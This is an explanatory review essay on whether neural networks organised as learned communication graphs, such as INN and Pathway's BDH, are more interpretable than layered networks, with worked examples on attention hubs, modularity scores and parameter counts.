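# Are Networks Built as Learned Communication Graphs More Interpretable than Layered Networks?

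## Layers, communication graphs and what counts as interpretable

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small adjustable calculations. Training adjusts these calculations until the output is useful, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the next word of a sentence. Nobody writes the resulting calculations by hand, so nobody knows in advance what each one does, and interpretability researchers try to find out.

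Most networks in use are layered, meaning that they apply a series of transformations, each to the output of the one before. A few designs instead consist of units that exchange messages over several rounds, with all the units updating in each round. Training determines how strongly each unit's messages affect every other unit, and the units and these learned strengths together make up a communication graph. Some designers of these networks claim that they are easier to understand than layered ones, because the pattern of connections shows which units are hubs and which are specialists. To judge this claim, we need to know how much the two kinds of network differ and what "easier to understand" means in testable terms.

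### Four units, two update rules

A unit is any component that a design treats as a node of its graph. It can be a single neuron, a small recurrent block with its own memory, or a whole module. For example, a network might have four units, A, B, C and D, each holding one number.

In a layered network the four units of one layer feed four new units in the next. Unit *i* of the new layer computes

$$x_i^{(r+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j^{(r)}\Big)$$

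where $x_j^{(r)}$ is the output of unit *j* in layer *r*, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that training gave to the connection from *j* to *i*, and σ is a simple bend in the line, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero.

In a communication graph the same four units stay in place and update together. A typical rule, which Salomon (2025), in *Intelligent Neural Networks*, used for a small language model, is

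$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \text{Memory}_i(h_i) + \sum_j a_{ij}\,\text{Message}_j(h_j)$$

The first term carries forward what unit *i* already held, and the second adds what it reads from the other units. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is how much weight unit *i* gives to unit *j*'s message, and each reading unit's weights sum to 1. Here is a made-up set of weights.

| | A's message | B's message | C's message | D's message | Row sum |
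|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B reads | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C reads | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D reads | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Column sum | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Suppose the units hold 1, 3, 0 and 2, and each sends its number as its message. Unit A then receives 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.1. If A adds this to its old value, it ends the round at 1 + 2.1 = 3.1. A layered network with the same sixteen numbers as its weights would also compute 2.1 for the first unit of its next layer, but A's old value would contribute only the 0.1 × 1 term.

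Each of the four rows sums to 1 by construction, so the row sums are uninformative. A column sum is a unit's received attention. The columns must also average 1, and B's 2.2 is more than twice that. This makes B a hub, meaning a unit with far more or far stronger connections than the average unit, though there is no standard cut-off. A specialist should mean a unit that does one narrow, identifiable job. Some papers would call D a specialist just because it has the lowest received attention, 0.5, but the table doesn't show what job D does or whether it does only one.

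Papers often report column sums like these as "in-degree". This can be confusing, because a node's in-degree is the number or total strength of the edges pointing into it, which depends on how the arrows are drawn. If an arrow runs from the reader to the unit it reads, B's in-degree is 2.2. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) does the opposite and treats high attention from *i* to *j* as an edge from *j* to *i*, the direction in which information travels. Under that convention, 2.2 is B's out-degree and every unit in the table has an in-degree of 1, so in-degree no longer identifies B as a hub.

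In a layered network, weights can be negative and rows can sum to any value, so a unit's column may add up to zero even though the unit affects everything downstream. Finding hubs therefore requires adding up absolute values or choosing another measure of strength.

### Fixed, recomputed and recovered graphs

Some communication graphs are fixed once training ends, so the wiring is the same for every input. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann, 2026) introduces Learned Wiring, a method that produces such graphs. Each neuron has a learned position in a three-dimensional space, and two neurons connect only if they lie within a fixed radius of each other. Training adjusts the positions and the weights at the same time, and if a pair moves too far apart, the weight between them becomes exactly zero. The neurons are still arranged in layers,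 and only neurons in adjacent layers can connect, so a network can have both learned wiring and layers.

Other networks compute their connection strengths afresh for each input. Attention weights work this way, as does SyncNet, from *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026). In SyncNet, every module has a "phase", a vector of length 1, alongside its content. A message passes between two modules at full strength when their phases point the same way, not at all when the phases are at right angles, and with its sign reversed when they are opposed. The phases change at each internal step, partly in response to the modules' current content. Networks of this kind have no single graph, so a researcher has to average over many inputs to draw one, and the average can mislead. If A receives messages only from B on half the inputs and only from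 C on the other half, the averaged graph shows an even split that never occurs.

A graph can also come from analyzing a finished network, usually by taking a dense matrix and deleting every entry below a threshold. In the table above, a threshold of 0.5 leaves three edges, all leading to B, which form a perfect star. A threshold of 0.2 leaves ten of the sixteen entries. This lower threshold makes C look rather like a hub, with three of a possible four incoming edges, although its received attention is below average. Ordinary layered networks can be analyzed as graphs too. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) argues that even dense transformers, the layered architecture behind most language models, can be interpreted after the fact as groups of neurons that exchange messages. Attribution graphs, which trace the internal steps behind one particular output,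 are also products of analysis.

All of these differ from graph neural networks, though they share most of their arithmetic. A graph neural network processes data that is already a graph, such as a web of linked facts, and exploits that structure. *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs* (2020) contrasts this with language modelling. In a communication graph, the nodes are parts of the network itself, and the data can be plain text. Transformers make the distinction less clear. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, described them as passing messages on a fully connected graph of tokens (the word fragments of the input), and *X-LogSMask* (2026) proves that one standard transformer encoder layer amounts to one step of message passing on a complete graph. In both accounts, however, the nodes are pieces of the input. A hub in such a graph is a word that many other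 tokens draw information from, which is a fact about the sentence and need not correspond to any component that does a particular job.

### From rounds to layers and back

Run the four-unit graph for three rounds and write down every intermediate state. The result is four rows of four numbers, each row computed from the one before: a layered network of three steps. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, made the equivalence exact for a familiar case. A recurrent network that adds a correction to its own state at every step,

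$$h_t = K(h_{t-1}) + h_{t-1}$$

becomes, once unrolled in time, a deep residual network (a layered network in which each layer adds to its input and does not replace it) whose layers all share one set of weights. They also trained such networks to classify small photographs. Sharing the weights cut the number of parameters by orders of magnitude in some versions and left most of the accuracy intact. Salomon's network, for its part, runs for six rounds, which the paper itself counts as layers.

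The translation also works in the other direction. *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) proposed the relational graph, which treats the *i*-th input and *i*-th output of a layer as one node. Each node multiplies its neighbours' values by weights, sums the products and applies σ, so one layer is one round of message exchange. A fully connected layer of constant width is a complete graph, with every node linked to every other and to itself. Nodes can also hold several numbers each. For example, if a layer of width 65 is spread over four nodes, one node holds 17 numbers and the other three hold 16 each.

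Deleting an edge from the relational graph removes the matching weights from every layer. Arya and Lee (2026), in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, illustrated this with a four-node graph missing only the link between the first and third nodes, which leaves fourteen of the sixteen weights in each layer. Their networks differ from Liao and Poggio's in that each layer has its own separately trained weights, although the wiring is the same throughout. Tightly knit groups of nodes improved image classification in networks of moderate depth but worsened it at eight layers. Both of these relational-graph studies measured accuracy, so they leave open whether a sparser or more clustered graph is easier to interpret.

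The difference between communication graphs and layered networks is a matter of degree. A network can have more or fewer connections at exactly zero, and its connection strengths can depend on the input or not. Whether a unit persists across rounds probably matters most for interpretation. If B in round one and B in round five are the same component with the same weights, then "what does B do?" is a single question. In an ordinary layered network, the second neuron of layer one need not be related to the second neuron of layer five, and You and colleagues join them into one node by convention.

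### A definition one can test

Papers often use the word "interpretable" but seldom define it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the term covers several distinct ideas and that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's categories.

Lipton's main distinction is between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily exposing its mechanism. Heat maps over photographs and verbal justifications from a second model are both post-hoc explanations. Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and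 calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably converges to a unique solution. Lipton granted linear models algorithmic transparency, but denied that any type of model is inherently simulatable, because a deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to work through than a compact neural network. For the same reason, we should not assume that a network is simulatable just because it is built as a graph.

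Communication graphs are supposed to be transparent, or interpretable by design, which means that people can understand them because of how they were built, without applying a separate method after training. To test this claim, we need to check whether a person can say what a part of the network does, predict what will happen when that part changes, and do both with less effort than in a network of similar size that learned the same task about as well. Effort might be measured in hours of work, computation, or the number of parts somebody has to inspect.

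"B receives the most attention" describes B's position, so it fails the first condition. "B keeps track of whether a quotation is open" would meet that condition if true. It also lets us predict that silencing B would stop the network from closing its quotation marks but leave the rest of its output much the same. From the table alone, we can predict only that A would lose the source of 60 per cent of what it reads, not what the network would then get wrong.

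The second and third conditions have precedents in experiments on people, mostly with much simpler models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants calculated a model's output for a given input, then its output after a change to that input. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes simulatability as reproducing an output within a reasonable margin of error and time. It notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring this, and instead uses the rate of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The effort required is therefore the least standardised part of the definition, and a designer who wants to win the comparison has some freedom in choosing how to measure it.

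Whether seeing a network's workings helps people understand it has to be tested. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few input features were better at simulating its predictions. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing when a model had made a sizeable mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. A learned communication graph could cause the same problem, since attention among only 32 units fills a table of 1,024 entries.

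### Newman's Q

Besides hubs and specialists, claims about graph-built networks often concern modules, groups of units that connect mainly among themselves. The usual measure of this structural modularity is Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004 in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Divide the units into groups, and then

$$Q = \sum_g \big(e_{gg} - a_g^2\big)$$

Here $e_{gg}$ is the fraction of all connections that fall inside group *g*, and $a_g$ is the fraction of all connection ends that attach to units in that group. The formula subtracts $a_g^2$, the share of connections expected inside group *g* if connections ignored the groups. Without the subtraction, putting every unit into one group would earn a perfect score. Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that a good division must have fewer connections between groups than one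 would expect, not just few connections.

Put A and B in one group and C and D in the other, with simple two-way connections and no self-connections.

| Connections present | Share inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A–B, C–D and B–C | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| All six pairs | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.17 |

The first line gives the highest Q possible for two groups. The share inside groups cannot exceed 1. The chance share is $a_1^2 + a_2^2$, where the two fractions sum to 1, and it is smallest when they are equal, at ¼ + ¼ = ½. Q therefore cannot exceed ½. The maximum is lower for unequal groups. If one group has nine-tenths of the connection ends, for example, Q cannot exceed 0.18. For *c* groups the maximum is 1 − 1/*c*, so a Q of 0.4 is 80 per cent of the maximum for two groups but only 44 per cent for ten. Arya and Lee warn against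 comparing Q directly across networks with different sizes or numbers of groups for reasons like this.

*Resolution limit in community detection*, by Fortunato and Barthélemy, shows that a random graph can have a high Q by chance, so a network's Q means little until one compares it with that of a random graph of the same size. The paper also shows that searching for the division with the highest Q can miss real groups. In its example, 30 tight clusters of five nodes form a ring, with a single link between neighbouring clusters. The true division has a Q of 0.876, but merging the clusters in pairs gives 0.888, so the search returns 15 groups instead of 30.

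Even a correct division into modules describes only the wiring. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023), a survey that found no universally agreed definition of modularity, lists the autonomy of modules separately from their functional specialisation (different modules doing different parts of a task). Willems and colleagues point out that building a network from separate modules does not guarantee that the modules take on separate roles. The presence of a hub also does not imply modules. If the attention weights in the four-unit table are treated as fractional two-way connections, every possible split into two groups gives a Q slightly below zero, because each split either separates B from at least one unit that reads it heavily or leaves B in a group so large that chance alone would predict heavy connections within it.

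## The claim that graph organisation makes hubs and specialists visible

Salomon, an independent researcher, made the most direct version of the claim about hubs and specialists in the November 2025 paper *Intelligent Neural Networks*. The paper, which is also the source of the update rule in the four-unit example, describes a network called INN. Salomon starts from the biology of the brain, where neurons keep an internal state and communicate selectively, and describes the units of a layered network as passive and uniformly connected. INN therefore gives each unit a memory and lets training determine which other units it reads.

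Salomon lists interpretability among the paper's main contributions, writing that the units develop "interpretable specializations (hubs, specific roles), offering transparency lacking in monolithic layers". Supporting this claim would require showing that INN's units have identifiable roles and that a comparable layered network is harder to interpret.

### How INN predicts a character

INN's main task is to predict the next character in Text8, a benchmark of about 100 million characters from Wikipedia with an alphabet of 27 symbols. The network turns each character into a vector of 256 numbers and gives the same vector to each of its 32 units. The units then go through six rounds of updates, each with a memory step and a communication step.

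In the memory step, every unit passes its 256 numbers through a Mamba block, a component from Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023). A Mamba block reads a text in order and keeps a running memory of fixed size. The current input determines how much of the old memory survives. In the simplest case the rule is

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_t$ is the memory, and $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the block calculates from the input. Suppose the memory holds 4 and the input is 10. If $g_t$ is 0.1, the new memory is 4.6 and the block has mostly ignored the input. If $g_t$ is 0.9, the new memory is 9.4 and the block has mostly forgotten the past. The blocks in INN are much bigger than this. A standard block widens the 256 numbers to 512 channels, and Salomon's setting gives each channel 16 memory values, which makes 8,192 per unit. What Salomon calls an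 "Intelligent Neuron" is really a small recurrent network. The unit adds the block's output to what it already held.

In the communication step, the units receive information from one another. Each unit's state yields a query and a key, and the match between unit *i*'s query and unit *j*'s key determines the attention weight $a_{ij}$. The update then works as in the four-unit example, except that INN rescales the weighted total before adding it to the unit's state. This happens separately at every position in the text, so information about earlier characters can come only through the Mamba memories. Salomon describes the communication step as a neuron "knowing to whom to send signals", but the attention weights divide up what a unit receives, not what it sends.

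After the sixth round, INN averages the 32 units and converts the average into a probability for each possible next character. Each unit has equal weight in the average, so a unit can affect the prediction even if it receives little or no attention from the other units.

### The reported hubs and specialists

Salomon averaged the attention weights over the validation set (text not used for training) and plotted them as a heat map, in which vertical bands mark the units that many others take input from. An appendix gives the numbers.

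| Measurement | Result | Salomon's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Received attention | Units 5, 9 and 14 exceed 1.5 times the average | Hubs |
| "Connectivity" | Units 2, 8 and 13 fall below 0.6 times the average | Specialists |
| Activation below 0.1 | 30% of unit–character pairs | Selective specialisation |
| Variance of activation | High in units 3, 7 and 11 | Selective activation |
| Mean activation | Highest in unit 7 (0.68), lowest in unit 12 (0.31) | None given |
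| Average degree | 12.3 in round 1, 7.8 in round 4 | A dense graph becomes sparser |

These are the only measurements behind the interpretability claim. The hubs are fairly weak. With 32 units, an average unit gets 3.1 per cent of each reader's attention, so a unit just over Salomon's threshold for a hub gets 4.7 per cent. By comparison, B got 55 per cent in the four-unit table.

The figure for specialists depends on what "connectivity" means, which Salomon does not define. If it means attention received, the three specialists each get less than 1.9 per cent of the average reader's attention. If it means attention given plus attention received, they get far less. Each unit gives out attention totalling exactly 1, so the combined measure averages 2, and the specialist cutoff of 0.6 times the average is 1.2. A unit below that cutoff receives less than 0.2, a fifth of the average attention received.

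Salomon suggests a role only for the hubs, "a specialized integration function". Integration would mean combining messages from many sources, but received attention measures how much other units read a hub, which sounds more like broadcasting. Salomon suggests no role for units 2, 8 and 13, the supposed specialists.

The activation figures have a similar gap. On average, 30 per cent of the 32 units, or about 10, are near zero on each character, which leaves about 22 active. A unit that is near zero on one character doesn't necessarily do one narrow thing on others. It is also unclear what the threshold of 0.1 applies to, since a unit's state is 256 numbers and Salomon doesn't explain how they are reduced to one. Elsewhere, Salomon presents a plot of activation patterns that shift from character to character as a sign of "distributed representation". That term normally means that many units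 jointly carry each piece of information, which is close to the opposite of specialisation. A network could contain some of both, but then readers would want to know which units are specialised and which are not.

The fall in average degree also depends on a cut-off. Attention weights of this kind are never exactly zero, so without a cut-off every unit reads all 32 units in every round. Salomon must have discarded weights below some threshold to get an average degree of 12.3, but does not state the threshold. The choice can change the graph a great deal, as it did with four units. Salomon also gives the degree for only two of the six rounds, so the drop from 12.3 to 7.8 may be part of a steady trend, or the degree may rise again in rounds five and six.

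The appendix mentions ten different units by number, all between 2 and 14, although the network has 32 units. Ten different numbers drawn at random from 1 to 32 would all be 14 or lower about once in 64,000 tries. Perhaps Salomon picked examples from the start of the list, or perhaps the figures come from a smaller network than the one that produced the Text8 scores. In a network of 16 units, a degree of 12.3 would be 77 per cent of the maximum rather than 38 per cent, and "dense" would describe it better.

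### The Text8 scores and the ablations

Salomon measured prediction in bits per character, the average of −log₂ of the probability the network assigned to the character that came next. Lower scores are better. Guessing evenly among 27 symbols would score 4.75, and INN's score of 1.705 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 31 per cent for the correct character.

| Network | Parameters | Bits per character |
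|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older type of recurrent network | 4.2 million | 1.682 |
| INN | 4.2 million | 1.705 |
| Transformer | 4.7 million | 2.055 |
| Mamba blocks stacked in layers | 2.6 million | 3.438 |
| INN without communication | not given | 1.998 |
| INN with static communication | not given | 2.085 |

INN is a usable language model by this measure, though not a strong one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (2018) reports Text8 scores of 1.45 for a convolutional network, 1.50 for an LSTM and 1.69 for a recurrent network without gates, each with about 5 million parameters. All three beat INN, and the 2018 LSTM beats Salomon's by a wide margin, so the "highly optimized" baseline that INN matches was probably not so well optimised. An LSTM in *baseVultra* (2026) scored 1.837 with only 193,000 parameters, and INN scores 0.13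 better with about 22 times as many. Training budgets differ between these papers, so small gaps mean little.

The results on other texts are mixed. On the character-level version of WikiText-2, INN's perplexity was 3.61, slightly worse than the LSTM's 3.57 and the Transformer's 3.49. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a network is choosing between, so lower is again better.) On Penn TreeBank, where the network predicts whole words from a vocabulary of 10,000, INN scored 207, close to the Transformer's 210 but far behind the LSTM's 166. Salomon attributes this to the large table of word vectors, which takes up parameters that the units would otherwise have.

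The last two rows of the table are ablations that test the graph itself. When Salomon removed communication between the units, the score worsened from 1.705 to 1.998. When the units exchanged messages using weights that stayed fixed during training, the score was 2.085, worse than with no messages. Salomon concludes that communication helps only if it is selective.

This is reasonable as far as it goes, but the numbers have a labelling problem. In one table, 1.705 and 3.438 are test scores after training on the full 100 million characters. In the table of ablations, the same two numbers, identical to three decimals, are training scores on a subset of 20 million. At least one of these labels must be wrong. If the 1.705 comes from the full dataset and the 1.998 from the subset, then part of the difference between them could be due to the data and not to communication. (The running times don't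 agree either: Salomon writes of a 50-fold slowdown compared with optimised LSTMs and Transformers, beside a table in which INN takes 12 seconds per pass through the data and the LSTM takes 8.)

Salomon makes the bolder claim that the graph "acts as a structural stabilizer", because INN converged and the stacked Mamba blocks did not. But INN without communication has no graph either, and it reached 1.998 while the stack reached 3.438, so something other than message passing must explain that difference. It may be the wiring around the blocks. Gu and Dao put normalisation and residual connections between their blocks as standard, and INN adds each block's output to its input, but Salomon does not say whether the stack did the same. The learning rate may also explain the difference. Salomon trained the stack with the same high-learning-rate schedule as INN, and the stack might have trained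 well under a gentler one.

If the labels are right, though, and learned communication does save 0.29 bits per character, that would be good evidence that the units' messages are useful. But we couldn't infer from it what any message contains or which unit does what, because the saving could be just as large in a network where all 32 units contribute a little to everything.

### Counting the parameters

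Salomon calls the Mamba stack "parameter-matched", but it has 2.6 million parameters and INN has 4.2 million. The two networks seem instead to have the same number of Mamba blocks.

According to Gu and Dao, most of a block's parameters are in its linear projections. These projections have $3ED^2$ parameters, where *D* is the input width and *E* is the factor by which the block widens it. Here *D* is 256 and *E* is normally 2. The attention step needs projections for the queries, keys and messages and one more to recombine the result, each with 256 × 256 parameters.

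| Component | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Projections of one Mamba block | 3 × 2 × 256² | 393,216 |
| Smaller parts of the block, at their usual sizes | | 44,544 |
| One whole block | | 437,760 |
| Six blocks | 6 × 437,760 | 2,626,560 |
| Six sets of attention projections | 6 × 4 × 256² | 1,572,864 |
| Input and output tables for 27 symbols | 2 × 27 × 256 | 13,824 |
| Total | | 4,213,248 |

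Six Mamba blocks account for the stack's 2.6 million parameters, and six blocks plus six sets of attention projections account for INN's 4.2 million. Because a total of up to 4.25 million would still round to 4.2 million, INN could have about 37,000 parameters beyond these. That is some 1,100 for each of its 32 units, while a private Mamba block would need 437,760. If each unit had its own block and reused it in all six rounds, the blocks alone would still total 14 million.

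The units therefore appear to share their weights. The pseudo-code in Salomon's paper applies one Mamba block per round to all the units together, which fits the count better than the paper's equation does. The equation gives the memory function a subscript for the unit, $\text{Memory}_i$, which suggests that each unit has its own weights. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), by contrast, most of the parameters belong to individual modules, so that a module can keep its function even when other modules change.

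INN learns one set of weights for each round, and all its units share them. Units 5 and 6, for example, use identical weights in round one, and unit 5 uses different weights in round four. The units therefore lack the lasting identity that might have made a communication graph easier to interpret. In terms of its parameters, INN is a six-layer network that processes 32 versions of the text in parallel.

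The count also makes the Mamba stack's result more puzzling. With shared weights and no communication, INN is six Mamba blocks in a row, run 32 times and averaged. This is almost the same as the stack, yet Salomon reports 1.998 for this version of INN and 3.438 for the stack.

### What could make identical units differ

If the units share all their weights and also start from identical copies of the input, a further problem appears. Let every unit hold the same vector *v*. The shared Mamba block produces the same output for each of them, so they are still identical after the memory step. Their queries and keys are then identical too, every pair of units gets the same score *s*, and the attention weights are

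$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s}}{32\,e^{s}} = \frac{1}{32}$$

for all *i* and *j*. Each unit reads the average of 32 identical messages, which is just that message. The units leave the round as they entered it, all alike, and the same thing happens in the remaining five. Every unit's received attention is 32 × 1/32 = 1, so there are no hubs and no specialists, and the whole network does the work of one unit at 32 times the cost.

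Training cannot make identical units differ, because any change to the shared weights changes all the units equally. *Self-Attention Between Datapoints* (2021) proves the general principle that if one applies the same function to every row of a table, or lets the rows attend to one another, reordering the input rows only reorders the output rows in the same way. Swapping two identical rows leaves the input unchanged, so the output must also stay unchanged, and the two output rows must therefore be equal. Dropout, a training technique that sets numbers to zero at random, would make the copies differ briefly, but it favours no particular unit and researchers normally turn it off for evaluation.

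Something must cause the differences that Salomon reports between units. Research on slot attention, a method in which a few units with shared weights compete to represent parts of an input, suggests two possible causes. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), each slot starts from random values, drawn afresh from one distribution. This makes the slots different at first, but *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) points out that slots can become similar after an update and are then hard to separate. Random starting values also give a slot no identity that lasts across inputs, so the third slot on one input has no particular connection to the third slot on the next.

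The other possibility is to give each unit a small learned vector. *Inducing Meaningful Units from Character Sequences with Dynamic Capacity Slot Attention* (2021) tested this on text. When each slot had its own learned average starting value, the slots recovered word fragments better than when they all shared one, and many slots came to represent mostly segments at particular positions in the input.

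INN probably has something like this second arrangement. Units 5, 9 and 14 are hubs on average over the whole validation set, so whatever distinguishes them must stay the same across inputs, whereas fresh random values would average out. A learned vector (an embedding) of 256 numbers for each of the 32 units would add 8,192 parameters, or 0.2 per cent of the total, which is too few to change the rounded figure. Neither Salomon's equations nor the pseudo-code, which Salomon labels as simplified, includes such a vector. Readers would have to check the code released with the paper to find out what a "neuron" in INN is.

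If the units differ only in their embeddings, they could still specialise, as the slots that preferred particular positions show that different starting points can be enough. But explaining unit 5 would then mean explaining what a shared chain of six Mamba blocks and six attention steps does when it starts from vector 5 rather than vector 6. The units share more than 99 per cent of the relevant parameters, and the 32-by-32 table of attention weights does not show what the units compute. An interpretability researcher would face much the same task as with any six-layer network.

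### Experiments missing from the paper

Salomon's ablations remove or freeze all communication at once, so they test whether the graph as a whole is useful, but not how much each unit matters. To find out whether unit 5 matters more than unit 8, one could replace each unit's message with its average value, one unit at a time, and record how much the predictions worsen and on which characters. The network is small enough that this would take only 32 short evaluations. If the hubs were no more important than the other units, the heat map would be of little interest.

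No unit has a labelled role either, although Salomon lists "specific roles" among the contributions. A label would be a statement such as "unit 8 is active at the start of a word", with a count of how often that is true. Text8 is a good dataset for looking for such roles because spaces, vowels and common word endings are easy to mark automatically.

All the scores and connectivity figures are single numbers with no spread across training runs. If hubs are a product of the design, a second run from a different random seed should produce a similar number of hubs of similar strength, though unit 5 need not be one of them because the numbering is arbitrary. A comparison with an untrained INN would also have been informative, because random embeddings alone will make some units more connected than others.

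The comparison with "monolithic layers" does not include measurements of hubs or specialists in layered networks. Salomon trained an LSTM and a Transformer on the same text but compared only their prediction scores with INN's. The Transformer has six layers of four attention heads each, and one could average and plot the attention tables of these 24 heads in the same way. In the LSTM, a matrix of recurrent weights connects the 512 hidden units of each layer, and the absolute weights would show whether some of those units are hubs. Salomon could have computed the fraction of near-zero activations for all three networks, but reports it only for INN.

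## A language model described as a graph of neurons

The AI company Pathway has developed a language model in which every unit has its own weights, whereas the units in Salomon's network seem to share nearly all of theirs. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) describe the model, BDH, as "designed for interpretability". Each unit is a single neuron, and even a small model has tens of thousands of them. Kosowski and colleagues report that the neurons form modules and hubs during training, and that some connections between neurons track a single concept, such as currencies.

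BDH comes in two versions. One is a theoretical model defined by rules for neurons that send signals along the edges of a graph. The other, BDH-GPU, is a compressed version that runs efficiently on graphics processors, and all the experiments use it. BDH-GPU does not store its graph explicitly, so anyone who wants to see it has to reconstruct it after training.

### Wires and synapses

In the theoretical model, each neuron *i* holds two main signals, $x_i$ and $y_i$, which are never negative. Wires and synapses connect the neurons. Training sets the strengths of the wires, which then stay fixed. Synapses start at zero and change while the model reads a text, so they serve as its short-term memory. The signals and synapses update in a repeating cycle of four rounds.

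| Round | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neurons read the memory | $a_i = \sum_j \sigma_{ij}\, x_j$ |
| 2 | Synapses strengthen | $\sigma_{ij}$ grows by $y_i\, x_j$ |
| 3 | The readings travel along one set of wires | $y_i = x_i \big(\sum_j G^y_{ij}\, a_j\big)^+$ |
| 4 | The new signals travel along another set | $x_i$ grows by $\big(\sum_j G^x_{ij}\, y_j\big)^+$ |

Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is the strength of the synapse from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, whereas in the layered network $\sigma$ was the "bend in the line". The $G$ terms are wire strengths, which can be positive (excitatory) or negative (inhibitory). The small plus sign sets negative totals to zero.

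Suppose neuron 7 has a *y* of 0.5 and neuron 3 then has an *x* of 0.8. Round 2 adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the synapse from 3 to 7. If neuron 3 later fires with an *x* of 1, neuron 7 receives an extra 0.4 in round 1. This is a form of Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that neurons strengthen their connection when they are active together. Kosowski and colleagues think of a synapse as a provisional rule of inference. The stronger the synapse, the more readily the model moves from one idea to the other. Synapses can also fade, which keeps the effects of old text from overwhelming those of new text.

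### Storing the graph in three matrices

A BDH with 32,768 neurons could have 32,768², or about 1.07 billion, wires in each of its two sets. BDH-GPU avoids tables of this size by using a matrix $E$ to compress the activity of all the neurons into 256 numbers. Every neuron calculates its input from these same numbers, using its own row of a second matrix, $D_x$ or $D_y$. Kosowski and colleagues compare the full graph to communication by wire and the compressed version to a noisy radio broadcast.

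The wires still exist implicitly, because multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying by their product. The strength of the wire from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

$$G^x_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{256} D_{ik}\,E_{kj}$$

With two numbers instead of 256, one neuron might send with the values 1 and 0.5, and another might receive with 0.8 and 0.6. The wire between them would then have strength 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The three matrices have a total of 25.2 million parameters, or 768 per neuron.

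This compression makes the graph harder to interpret. Training can't adjust one wire alone, because changing the numbers a neuron uses to send signals changes its wires to all the others. Kosowski and colleagues prove that BDH-GPU is a special case of the theoretical model, but only without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the models generally need to train at all. In this special case, every pair of neurons has a synapse, and the wiring is dense too. The researchers also construct an exact version of the wiring with far fewer edges by passing signals through 512 extra relay nodes, but each relay can connect to every neuron. Neither graph resembles the sparse one they later draw.

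BDH-GPU's neurons keep their identity across layers. The model has several layers, typically eight, that all use the same three matrices. Unlike a unit in Salomon's network, neuron 40 therefore has the same 768 parameters in every layer. However, each layer has its own memory, so a synapse between the same two neurons can hold different values in different layers.

The design does not seem to reduce performance much at the sizes tested. Kosowski and colleagues trained models of 25 million to 800 million parameters to translate transcripts of the European Parliament. An extended BDH-GPU with extra gating matched Transformers in the style of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at every size. They could therefore compare BDH's interpretability with that of a layered network of similar size and ability.

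### 46,820 connections out of 67 million

Kosowski and colleagues trained five models from different random seeds to look for structure in the wiring. Each model had 32,768 neurons, divided into four "heads" of 8,192. The model rescales each head's memory readings separately. They multiplied $D_x$ by $E$ and divided the result into 16 blocks, one for each pair of sending and receiving heads.

Kosowski and colleagues expected most entries in a block to be noise from the compression, spread evenly around zero. Real excitatory connections should appear as an excess of large positive values. In each of the five models, 12 of the 16 blocks fitted this pattern. The other four, all with the same sending head, had no such excess. The researchers suspect these blocks carry inhibitory signals and left them out of the analysis.

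The rest of the analysis uses one block from one model, which they chose "as representative". It covers the wires from one head to itself, which makes it easier to draw as a graph, but they don't explain how they judged that it was typical. Because the noise is symmetric, the negative values show roughly how much noise to expect among the positive ones. The excess begins to dominate at about 1.2, so Kosowski and colleagues kept the entries above 1.2 and set the rest to zero. This left 46,820 connections:

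$$\frac{46{,}820}{8{,}192^2} = \frac{46{,}820}{67{,}108{,}864} \approx 0.0007 \qquad\qquad \frac{46{,}820}{8{,}192} \approx 5.7$$

The graph includes 0.07 per cent of the entries, which gives the average neuron 5.7 outgoing and 5.7 incoming connections. Pathway's August 2026 explainer, *What emerges in trained BDH models*, shows the same graph but describes the model as having 8,192 neurons, which is only a quarter of the model. Some neurons might look much more or less like hubs if the graph included their connections to the other three heads.

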